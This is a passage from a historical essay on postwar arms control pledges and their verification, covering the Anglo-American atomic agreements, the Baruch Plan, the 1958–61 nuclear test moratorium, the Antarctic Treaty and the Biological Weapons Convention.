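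Attlee and Truman then argued the point by cable. Attlee wrote that "full and effective" cooperation could not mean less than a full exchange of information. He said that Britain had left the large plants to the Americans during the war, confident that it could use what they learned, and that cooperation on raw materials was continuing. *Control of Atomic Weapons* quotes Truman's reply from his memoirs. Truman said nobody had told him that the memorandum obliged the United States to help build another atomic plant, and "Had that been done, I would not have signed". He also did not want people to say that he had made such a deal the morning after calling for international control.

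On 1 August 1946 Truman signed the McMahon Act, which set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The act barred the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective safeguards against destructive use were in place.

Truman had a fair case for withholding plant information from Britain under the Quebec Agreement, which tied that information to finishing the bomb, a task now complete. His case was weaker under the Hyde Park paper, because Britain had not agreed to end the collaboration. His account of the exchange does not mention the paper, whose standing was doubtful because Roosevelt and Churchill had initialled it in private and Roosevelt had since died. Truman had signed the November memorandum himself, but its wording could cover either basic science or complete factory designs.

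### A promise that Congress had not seen

The secrecy of the wartime agreements made this dispute worse. No legislature had ratified them, and the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) shows that in February 1947 the department was still discussing what to do "if it became necessary" to tell the committees of Congress. Congress had therefore passed the McMahon Act without formal notice of the promises to Britain. Churchill had been almost as secretive at home. Attlee, his wartime deputy, recalled in the Commons that the War Cabinet had known that an agreement existed but not what it said.

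Truman's advisers disagreed about whether the United States had an atomic agreement with Britain. At a White House meeting in April 1947 the secretary of war, Robert Patterson, said that the British were bitter about the lack of information. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, said he could not see why, since there was no agreement. Truman said that he had made none lasting beyond the war. Lilienthal writes in *Memorandum by the Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal)* that he explained "as tactfully as I could" that there was a Quebec Agreement and that it also covered the use of the bomb in war, after which the others dropped the subject.

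Ignorance alone can hardly explain this. Truman had discussed the Quebec Agreement by name in his cable to Attlee a year earlier, and according to a note on the Hyde Park paper, Leahy received a copy in 1944 to pass to Churchill's scientific adviser. But Truman had not made either promise himself, and a law forbade him to carry them out as the British understood them.

Telling Congress earlier might not have saved the partnership. When Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper learned about the agreement, they were troubled that the United States had to ask Britain before using the bomb, and they wanted to end that requirement.

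### Uranium and the modus vivendi

Britain had uranium that the Americans needed. Since July 1946 the two countries had divided new ore equally. The British could not yet use their half, so it piled up while the American bomb programme ran short. By late 1947 the British stockpile was about 3,200 tons.

The Americans reopened the talks that November because they wanted most of the ore and an end to the consent clause. They also had leverage, since Britain was counting on Marshall Plan aid. Forrestal noted in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* that Vandenberg would feel bound to propose conditions on aid to Britain if the talks failed.

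The British negotiators arrived with cabinet orders not to ship any uranium. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), Lovett told a congressional committee that they changed their minds once the Americans had explained that no part of the Western world would be secure if the bomb programme suffered. On 7 January 1948 the three governments agreed on a "modus vivendi", an interim working arrangement. The United States would receive all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years, and Britain would run its stockpile down to what its plants needed. The Quebec Agreement lapsed, which ended Britain's right of consent. In return the Americans would exchange information in nine agreed areas, as far as their law allowed, though Lovett told the committee that this exchange too was "heavily loaded in our favor".

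The modus vivendi took the form of an agreed minute of the Combined Policy Committee. The Americans had rejected much the same form of agreement in April 1946 on the ground that it would have to be registered with the United Nations. The UN talks were now deadlocked, so an agreement could do them less harm, but the Americans also wanted this agreement, unlike the earlier one.

To divide the uranium, the partners had to disclose how they planned to use it, which helped verification by giving suspicious officials a record to check. Later in 1948 Lewis Strauss, an atomic energy commissioner, "discovered" that Britain was making plutonium and working on weapons. Bush, in *British Plutonium Production*, replied that the British had broken no agreement. The estimate they had submitted to obtain their share of ore listed two reactors for producing plutonium.

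Britain never recovered its right of consent. In December 1950, during the Korean War, Truman told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (1950) records Truman's answer that if a man's word was no good, writing it down made it no better. Truman's advisers had recommended against any commitment that restricted the United States, and the next day they drafted other language for the public communiqué. The advisers then asked the British to delete Truman's assurance from the minutes, but the British deleted it only from the copy they gave the Americans and kept it in their own.

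### International ownership as a warning system

The three governments had meanwhile offered to place atomic energy under international control. Their declaration of November 1945, reproduced in the cable *Addison to Chifley*, proposed that the UN commission work in stages, with each stage building enough confidence to begin the next. The governments would not share detailed industrial knowledge until enforceable safeguards existed, because producing power and making bombs involved much the same processes.

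Early in 1946 the State Department asked five consultants to design such a system. Lilienthal chaired the group, and Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, was a member. A committee under Dean Acheson supervised them. The consultants finished their plan, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, in March.

The consultants did not think that inspectors alone could enforce a ban on atomic weapons. In Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they blamed rivalry between nations. If each country could mine uranium and run its own reactors, each would want to keep up with the rest, and inspectors would have to judge whether a lawful plant was meant for an unlawful purpose. In its letter introducing the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Acheson's committee agreed that a mere promise to "outlaw" atomic weapons offered "little hope"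 of security.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that alone would control every dangerous activity, from uranium mining onwards. Governments and companies could still use radioactive tracers and small research reactors. This arrangement would give warning of violations in two ways. Because no country could lawfully own a uranium mine or a plutonium plant, anyone who found one would have proof of a violation without having to judge the owner's intentions. And if a government seized one of the Authority's plants, everyone would know at once. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among the nations, so other governments could respond to a seizure by taking over the ones on their own soil.

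Under the timing rule (*D* + *R* < *T*), the consultants accepted a shorter breakout (*T*) in exchange for immediate detection (*D*). Suppose a secret programme needs 60 months to produce a bomb, inspectors discover it in month 54, and the other countries need 9 months to arm themselves. They are ready in month 63, 3 months too late. If a seized plant can instead produce a bomb in 12 months, but the others learn of the seizure on the first day, they are ready in month 9. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the consultants could think it safe to put working plants on a possible enemy's territory. The scheme still depended on finding secret mines, and the consultants admitted that access to national territory would be a political as well as a technical problem. They wanted the Authority to take control of raw materials first.

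### Who would go first

The consultants left most of the order of the remaining steps to negotiators. They thought the order would affect whether governments accepted the plan but not whether it could work. The United States would have to give up its bombs, its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos and its knowledge, but it could give them up at different times. Sharing theory early might save a rival about a year, or no time at all. The consultants assured their American readers that if the effort collapsed partway, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

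Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a revised plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the international authority and added swift punishment for violators. Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later.

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | An international authority takes control of dangerous activities | A treaty bans making, keeping and using atomic weapons |
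| **American bombs** | The United States stops making them and disposes of them once controls work | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| **Enforcement** | Punishment that no great power can veto | National laws against violations; the Security Council veto stays |

Washington could argue that Gromyko was asking it to give up real bombs in return for a promise. The Soviet Union was a closed country, and his proposal included no inspectorate that could have found a hidden plant. The Soviets also had far more troops in Europe, and the bomb was the main American counterweight. Moscow had little to lose from a ban on weapons it did not yet have, and it was secretly working to build them. If it had cheated, the Americans might not have found out until the first Soviet test.

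The Soviet Union also had serious grounds for objecting to Baruch's plan. It would have had to open its territory to uranium surveys and hand over its mines while the Americans kept their bombs. The United States and its friends had a majority on the commission and could expect one on the Authority, so they would largely decide when controls were working well enough for the Americans to disarm. If the plan broke down halfway, the Soviet Union would have revealed its resources and the United States would still be armed, an imbalance the consultants had presented to Americans as a merit of the scheme.

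American conduct outside the talks did not help the negotiations. In December 1945, less than three weeks after the call for international control, the Combined Policy Committee reaffirmed its policy of seeking exclusive control of uranium and thorium deposits "wherever they might be situated". The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* list operations in the Congo, Portugal, Brazil and the Indian state of Travancore. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, told the members that there was no evidence of high-grade ore in the Soviet Union. Patterson saw no alternative to the policy until a wider arrangement offered adequate assurances. The policy was reasonable as insurance, but it meant that the Americans and British were buying up the materials they proposed to share. A memorandum to Truman, in the file *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of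 Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), had warned that Moscow would disapprove of an atomic partnership that left it out. In July 1946, while the UN commission was in session, the United States exploded two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

Baruch wanted to remove the veto so that a violator could not block its own punishment, while the Soviet Union wanted to keep it because it expected to be outvoted. This dispute may have mattered less than it seemed, because punishing either the United States or the Soviet Union would probably have meant war, however the Security Council voted. Under the consultants' original scheme, if one country seized the atomic plants on its soil, the others could have taken over the plants on theirs without waiting for a vote.

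Smaller steps might have made the order easier to accept. The Americans could, for example, have handed over some bombs each time the Soviets opened a region to surveyors. Neither side seriously explored such an exchange, and it would not have fully solved the problem. Even under Gromyko's plan, the Americans could have rearmed sooner than anyone else, because they would still have had the engineers who made their bombs. This commitment problem affected both sides, since the Americans expected to lose their lead within years and could not know what a stronger Soviet Union would do. Attlee told the Commonwealth prime ministers in 1946 that he was sceptical of control by an international inspectorate, according to the *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers*.

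In December 1946 the commission adopted the substance of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Talks continued without progress, and the Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council in June 1948. According to the State Department's *United States Views on the United Kingdom Aide-Mémoire of August 2, 1948* (1948), the American and British governments agreed by August that the real obstacle was Soviet behaviour towards the rest of the world. That explanation leaves out the plan's order of steps, which would have been hard for any weaker power to accept. The consultants had expected the American monopoly to last between five and twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about three and a half years after they wrote.

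## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

Once the Soviet Union had its own bomb, the United States no longer had a monopoly to bargain over. By the mid-1950s the great powers were discussing a smaller step, a halt to nuclear tests, which would leave existing weapons in place but make new ones harder to develop. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing by early November 1958 without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961.

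### How three countries stopped without a treaty

Fear of radioactive fallout did much to bring about the moratorium. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). In 1954, fallout from an American test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. That year President Dwight Eisenhower complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

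The Atomic Energy Commission and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. But in March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that by the end of the year the United States should be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon, so a halt would preserve its lead. When a country is ahead, its offer to stop is easier to believe if stopping benefits it, but the country that is behind then has more reason to resume.

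The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it was halting its own tests. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide whether inspectors could visit a suspicious site.

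On 22 August, the day after the scientists finished, Eisenhower offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union" (Eisenhower, 1958, *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*). The treaty could then extend the halt a year at a time, provided that an inspection system was working and other arms control talks were making progress. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, asked for American weapon design information in return for joining the halt. Eisenhower agreed, restoring some of the exchange that Congress had ended in 1946.

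According to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*, the official American history (Ogle 1985), the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the proposed date of 31 October for talks but did not agree to a moratorium. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all tested intensively in September and October. The United States stopped on 30 October, but the Soviet Union continued until 3 November, after the talks had opened.

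On 7 November, Eisenhower declared in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet tests had relieved the United States of any obligation under its offer. He said the United States would continue its suspension "for the time being" but would have to reconsider if the Soviet Union did not soon stop testing too. The Soviet Union did stop, and the halt lasted three years.

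### What remained of the promises by 1960

In August 1959 the Americans and the British extended their suspension by two months, to 31 December. The next day, Time reported, the Soviet Union announced that it would not resume testing until another country did. The United States could either let the halt continue or take the blame for ending it. Some Americans preferred to resume first. Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, argued that autumn for resuming tests underground, according to Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*.

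In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (29 December 1959), Eisenhower let the American pledge lapse. The United States considered itself "free to resume" testing but would announce its intention first, though he did not say how far in advance. Meanwhile, it would continue weapons research and laboratory experiments. From January 1960, therefore, the United States had promised only to give notice, and the Soviet Union had promised only not to resume testing first.

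Neither country tested for another twenty months. Fear of blame probably did more to prevent tests than the wording of either promise. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* on the subject predicted that most peoples and many governments would expect new American explosions to lead the Soviet Union to resume testing as well.

The temptation to resume testing grew during the moratorium because laboratories on both sides kept designing weapons they could not test. The first country to resume would be able to try out several years of designs. Ogle records that the Los Alamos laboratory had five devices ready to test by May 1961.

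### France as the outsider

France took part in neither the talks nor the moratorium, and in February 1960 it exploded its first nuclear bomb, in the Sahara. Under Time's wording of the Soviet promise, a test by any other country freed Moscow to resume testing. But the Soviet Union did not resume, and its negotiator in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, did not raise the French tests there until March 1961. He then accused the Americans and British of prolonging the talks to give their ally time to test, and he implied that France might be testing on their behalf. After the fourth French test, on 25 April, he warned that more of them might "compel" the Soviet Union to resume.

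His complaint was reasonable, because three countries had agreed to stop testing and a fourth, allied with two of them, had not. But the Soviet Union waited eighteen months after the first French explosion before testing again, so the French programme looks more like a justification than a cause. Some opponents of the French tests thought so too. Time quoted a Nigerian trade union leader, Lawrence Borha, who recalled that Russia had professed solidarity with Africans campaigning against the Sahara tests and asked what had become of that solidarity.

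### The Soviet resumption

The talks were going badly by the spring of 1961. In March the Soviet Union proposed that three administrators, one Soviet, one Western and one neutral, run the control commission and agree on every major step, which would have given Moscow a veto over inspections. According to a State Department *Editorial Note*, John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, concluded in April that the Soviet negotiators meant to avoid a prompt agreement.

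President John F. Kennedy was also under pressure to test. In February the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had urged him to resume testing if sixty days of negotiation produced no agreement. In a Gallup poll in July, the public favoured resuming by more than two to one. In early August he decided to prepare for underground tests but not to hold any until the world could see that he had tried everything else.

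The Soviet government announced on 30 August that it would resume testing. It cited the French nuclear tests and Western threats over Berlin, where East Germany had closed the border earlier that month. It also alleged that the United States was about to start testing underground and was only waiting for a pretext. The White House (1961) called the announcement "primarily a form of atomic blackmail".

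The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September with an explosion in the atmosphere over central Asia. Kennedy and Macmillan responded by offering to ban tests that caused fallout, but the Soviet Union kept testing. On 5 September Kennedy (1961) ordered American tests to resume "in the laboratory and underground, with no fallout".

The Soviet series consisted of 45 explosions in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton (1,000 kilotons). Ogle's history puts the largest, on 30 October, at 63 megatons, while the website sakharov.space gives 50 megatons, the more common figure today.

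The United States held its first underground test on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. It did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, more than five months after the Soviet series had ended. Kennedy had political reasons to delay, but the Americans had also dismantled most of their testing facilities in Nevada and the Pacific. The task force that had run the Pacific tests closed on 30 June 1961, two months before it was needed. Underground testing started quickly partly through luck, because the laboratories had kept experienced staff busy on related projects, such as the use of nuclear explosions for excavation.

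Whether the Soviet Union broke a pledge is arguable. It had signed nothing, and it gave two days' notice, when the Americans had promised only to give notice. But it had said in 1959 that it would not be the first to resume testing, and it was the first, unless French tests count. Its conduct at the talks is harder to defend, because it kept negotiating while preparing a test series that would make the negotiations pointless.

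American officials later agreed that the tests had improved the Soviet stockpile, and Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported large advances in the explosive power of Soviet weapons for a given weight. But in September 1961, American intelligence agencies thought it very unlikely that the tests could produce usable new weapons within the next few months. Under the timing rule, an eight-month delay in responding was tolerable because the breakout time was longer.

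### Explosions and preparations

The White House announced the first Soviet explosion on the day it happened. Preparations were much harder to detect. On 7 September American agencies estimated, in the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), that Moscow had probably decided in late July to test, after preparing its sites "for many months" in case it did. At a later meeting, recorded in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, the American official Herbert Scoville said he thought the Soviet Union had probably begun arranging the logistics in the spring of 1961 and had not started the heavy build-up in the Arctic until July. Design work had obviously gone on since 1958.

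These are American estimates made afterward, but Soviet evidence fits them reasonably well. The physicist Andrei Sakharov urged Khrushchev in July 1961 not to resume testing, and Khrushchev angrily told him not to interfere. At the end of that month, Khrushchev told McCloy that his scientists were pressing him to test and that he had so far put off the decision.

American agencies do not seem to have foreseen the Soviet test series early enough to affect policy. In August a scientific panel told Kennedy that the Soviet Union could have tested secretly during the moratorium, but that there was no evidence either way. On 28 August the Soviet Union warned aircraft away from an area over Siberia. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Soviet announcement of renewed testing, Washington learned of the announcement through intelligence channels two days later, before the broadcast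 and in time to begin drafting a reply. Kennedy said afterwards that the Soviet Union had "prepared to test while we were at the table negotiating with them".

The Americans had been preparing too, on a much smaller scale. In June 1961 officials approved work on holes and tunnels in Nevada and charged it to Vela Uniform, a research programme for detecting underground explosions. General Austin Betts, who directed the Atomic Energy Commission's military work, had warned that disclosure might suggest the United States was not negotiating in good faith. Reporters toured the site in July and wrote about the tunnels. Neither country had promised not to prepare for tests. An inspector in one of the tunnels might also have had trouble telling test preparations from detection research.

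### Twenty inspections or three

The negotiators had meanwhile been trying to replace the moratorium with a treaty banning all tests. The main obstacle was that an underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States wanted inspectors to visit some of the suspicious sites, while the Soviet Union wanted few visits and, at first, a veto over each one.

A mistake by the US Air Force made agreement harder. In January 1959 the Americans announced that, according to new data from their last tests, many more earthquakes than expected would be indistinguishable from explosions. The Soviet delegation called this a diversion and refused to discuss it. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles admitted privately that the change would look like a "breach of faith". The Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but it kept the work so secret that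 nobody found the error for several years.

In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested a way around the veto. The parties would agree on a fixed number of visits a year, so that nobody need vote on each one, and the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect". They then argued about the number:

| | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| **Mid-1959** | Officials privately discuss 100 a year | "No large number" |
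| **April 1961** | 20 | 3 |
| **May 1961** | 12 | 3 |
| **Winter of 1962–63** | 8 to 10, with Kennedy willing to consider 5 or 6 | 2 or 3 |

Burr and Montford explain that the figure of 20 represented a fifth of the unidentified seismic events in the Soviet Union, which implies about 100 events a year. If five of those events were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they visited one, 20 visits would have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one test. The chance would be 42 per cent with 10 visits, 23 per cent with 5, and 14 per cent with 3. The gap between the two sides' proposals was therefore important in 1961. It mattered much less by early 1963, when both sides were proposing so few inspections that they would probably miss a short series of tests. Intelligence could have improved these odds by directing inspectors to the most likely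 sites.

The two sides also disagreed about what the inspectors were for. Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country, which was what the Soviet leaders feared. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

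### The treaty of 1963

The negotiators could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests, so they eventually left those tests out. On 5 August 1963 the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Underground testing remained legal as long as the radioactive debris stayed within the country's borders. A party could withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

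The Americans had proposed a partial ban of this kind as early as 1959, and Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963. He changed his mind after the Cuban missile crisis, secret correspondence and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy. He may also have hoped to isolate China, which was working on a bomb. France and China refused to sign and together conducted more than 70 atmospheric tests in the following years. The three original parties conducted none in that period.

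The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Each government had to give up only one way of testing, and the one that remained could give their laboratories most of what they wanted. The pledge was therefore easier to keep than a complete ban would have been, but also less valuable.

### Does readiness to resume help?

The Joint Chiefs could have defeated the treaty in the Senate by testifying against it, but they supported it once Kennedy had accepted four safeguards. The United States would test vigorously underground, maintain strong weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability to monitor other countries. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

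Readiness to resume testing can make a pledge not to test more stable by reducing what a violator could gain. If the United States had been able to start atmospheric tests within two months in 1961, the Soviet Union would have gained much less time by testing first. Readiness also reassures people at home who fear that their government will trust the other side too much, and in 1963 that reassurance helped win many Senate votes for the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

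Keeping aircraft and crews ready to respond to a breach would also make it easier for the United States to break the agreement quickly itself, so Moscow has to consider a shorter American breakout time. Moscow had already made a similar argument in 1961, when it cited expected American underground tests to justify its own tests. The charge was self-serving, since Soviet preparations were much larger, but it had some basis.

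The Air Force at first took the atmospheric safeguard seriously. It converted aircraft to drop bombs, collect samples and measure explosions, and it held regular exercises with laboratory staff. As a return to atmospheric testing seemed less likely, the programme lost money and experienced people. It had effectively ended by 1975, when the Air Force withdrew its support and President Gerald Ford deleted the word "promptly" from the safeguard. The treaty outlasted the programme, which suggests that readiness was more useful for getting the treaty approved than for keeping the Soviet Union in compliance. Permission to test underground and the near certainty that an atmospheric test would be detected probably did more to keep it in compliance.

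The weapons specialists who finished Ogle's history after his death thought instead that a country that stops testing loses its experts and starts to trust calculations too much. They quoted Robert Thorn, a deputy director of Los Alamos, who said in 1985 that his laboratory had certified some untested weapons during the moratorium and that not all of them worked when it tested them afterwards. Thorn and the editors had spent their careers in weapons work and had an interest in more tests, but the failures he described were real drawbacks of keeping the pledge.

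### The present moratorium

Testing largely stopped again in the 1990s. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992. In 1996 the five established nuclear powers signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion and provides for on-site inspections once in force. It cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, had not by the end of 2025. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The governments that have refrained from testing are therefore relying on a moratorium again, now supported by a worldwide monitoring network.

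Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying that it would not test unless the United States did. In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered American nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the tests under discussion would not involve nuclear explosions. President Vladimir Putin then told Russian officials to draft proposals on possible preparations for testing.

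In February 2026 an American under secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secretly conducting a small nuclear test in June 2020 and muffling the signal. China denied it. The organisation that runs the monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time, but its instruments can miss very small explosions. An inspection might have helped settle the matter, but no country can demand one until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is in force.

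## The Antarctic Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention

In December 1959, while its negotiators in Geneva were resisting inspections on Soviet soil, the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty, which let foreigners inspect its Antarctic stations at any time. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections. As far as anyone knows, it kept its Antarctic pledge, but it violated the biological weapons ban on an enormous scale.

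The two pledges differed in inspection, which is the obvious explanation, but also in how much a violator could gain and how easily others could have noticed a violation.

### Freezing the claims to Antarctica

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and reserved the right to make their own. According to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023), the treaty's twelve signatories were the countries whose scientists had worked in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. They agreed to use the continent only for peaceful purposes and banned military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. Soldiers may go there to support scientists, provided their government gives notice.

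In ordinary international law, a state can strengthen its title to remote land by occupying and governing it for a long time without effective protest, so each country had a reason to build stations in Antarctica before its rivals did. Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, no activity while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim or create a new right of sovereignty, and countries may not make new claims or enlarge old ones. The article also protects existing claims and objections to them, so Argentina and Britain could both sign without conceding anything to each other.

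The article therefore removes much of the reward for breaking the pledge. A country that runs a station in Australia's sector for sixty years has no better legal title than when it started. It does gain influence, because a country that joined the treaty later must do substantial research in Antarctica to get a vote at treaty meetings. And since the freeze lasts only as long as the treaty, a government that expects the treaty to collapse may still want to keep people there.

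*Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that the claimants also wanted to keep the continent demilitarised so that no one could threaten their homelands from territory they claimed but could not administer.

### Inspection at any time

Under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty, each country with a vote may appoint observers, who can enter any station at any time. They may also inspect equipment, observe from the air, and board ships and aircraft at the places where they load or unload. Inspections need nobody's permission, and the host has no veto of the kind the Soviet Union was demanding in Geneva.

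By a recent count, Antarctic Treaty parties had made 386 inspections since the early 1960s, or six or seven a year, and 23 of the 29 voting countries had taken part. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia conducts treaty inspection of Antarctic stations* counted 76 stations in 2020, so at that rate the average station would be inspected less than once a decade, even if inspectors went nowhere else.

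In practice, inspections are uneven. In January 2020 an Australian team inspected six sites, including two Chinese and one Russian. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020*, nobody had inspected four of them before, and no team had been on the ground at the Russian station, Molodezhnaya, since 1983. HSToday reported that an American team visited three stations a few weeks later, in the first American inspection since 2012. The Australians had just visited two of the three. Australia has carried out inspections on only 12 occasions since 1963, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Treaty inspections*.

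Distance and weather explain most of this. Press and McGee (2026) add in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* that inspectors usually give notice because arriving unannounced can be dangerous. This notice would often give a host time to hide something small, though hardly something as large as an airstrip.

Australian inspectors had full access in 2020 and found a high level of compliance. It seems that no inspection team has ever reported a secret military base. Most criticism in the published reports concerns waste, fuel storage and other environmental matters, which the parties added to the inspectors' work in 1991. If inspectors find a breach, no central authority can order the offender to stop. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* lists negotiation and arbitration as remedies, with the International Court of Justice available only if every party to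 the dispute agrees.

### Oil surveys and new stations

In 1991 the parties also banned all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. Russian ships have carried out seismic surveys in the Southern Ocean for years, and in May 2024 a committee of the British parliament heard evidence that they were prospecting for oil and gas. News reports put the oil at 511 billion barrels, a figure for what the rocks might hold, whether or not anyone could extract it. Russia said the surveys were scientific, and the British government told the committee that Russia had repeated its commitment to the ban.

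An inspection could not easily establish whether the survey's sponsor was interested in the continent's history or its oil. Article VII opens ships to inspectors where they load and unload, but a survey takes place at sea. Even an observer on board would see the same instruments and data in either case. The clearest evidence would be in Moscow, in the plans and budgets of the state company that owns the ship.

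The dispute over new stations is similar. In February 2024 China opened Qinling, its fifth Antarctic station, on Inexpressible Island in the Ross Sea. Western analysts had warned that its antennas could track satellites or intercept signals from Australia and New Zealand. China says the station is for science. Australian and American inspectors visited the island in 2020, before China built the permanent station, so their reports cannot show whether its antennas have these uses. Press and McGee note that critics doubt whether inspections can detect equipment with both civilian and military uses, but do not take a side.

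Such equipment is a much larger problem in biology, where almost everything a weapons programme needs also has a lawful use.

### What the parties renounced in 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also renounce weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents or toxins. Members had to destroy any stocks or convert them to peaceful use within nine months. They also may not help anyone else acquire such weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war.

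The wording of the Biological Weapons Convention lets a laboratory keep dangerous microbes to develop vaccines. Because the legality depends on what a laboratory intends to do with a microbe, one laboratory may lawfully hold the same microbe that another holds unlawfully.

The negotiators left inspection out of the Biological Weapons Convention for three main reasons. The Soviet Union refused to have inspectors on its territory, Western governments doubted that inspectors could tell a weapons laboratory from a medical one, and the United States thought it could tolerate some cheating. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before there was any treaty, after advisers told him that they were unreliable in battle and that nuclear weapons would deter an attack. A British draft of 1969 would have let the UN secretary-general investigate alleged use of the weapons,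 but the negotiators dropped this provision.

Nixon's decision made the American pledge more believable, because a government has little reason to break a promise to give up weapons it considers useless. It also led Washington to assume that other governments would reach the same conclusion.

A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another can ask for consultations under Article V. Under Article VI it can complain to the UN Security Council, with whatever evidence it has, and all members promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. But any of the Council's five permanent members, including the United States and Russia (formerly the Soviet Union), can veto an investigation. Nobody lodged a complaint under Article VI for nearly fifty years, until Russia did in October 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories.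 The United States replied that it was paying for public health and safety. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten Council members abstained.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union already had biological weapons when it signed the convention. Within about two years its leaders had approved a large expansion, partly through a new organisation called Biopreparat, whose official purpose was to develop drugs and vaccines for civilians. Biopreparat did some of that work, which made it a good cover. By the 1980s the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

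Kanatjan Alibekov, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. They assumed that the Americans had only hidden their programme better. This suggests that the lack of inspection harmed the honest side too, because the United States could not prove that it had kept its word. It does not excuse the Soviet leaders, who could have stopped their own programme or asked for mutual inspections.

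In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a release from a military laboratory in the city. In March 1980 the United States asked the Soviet Union for an explanation and was again told that the cause was contaminated meat. The United States never took the matter to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

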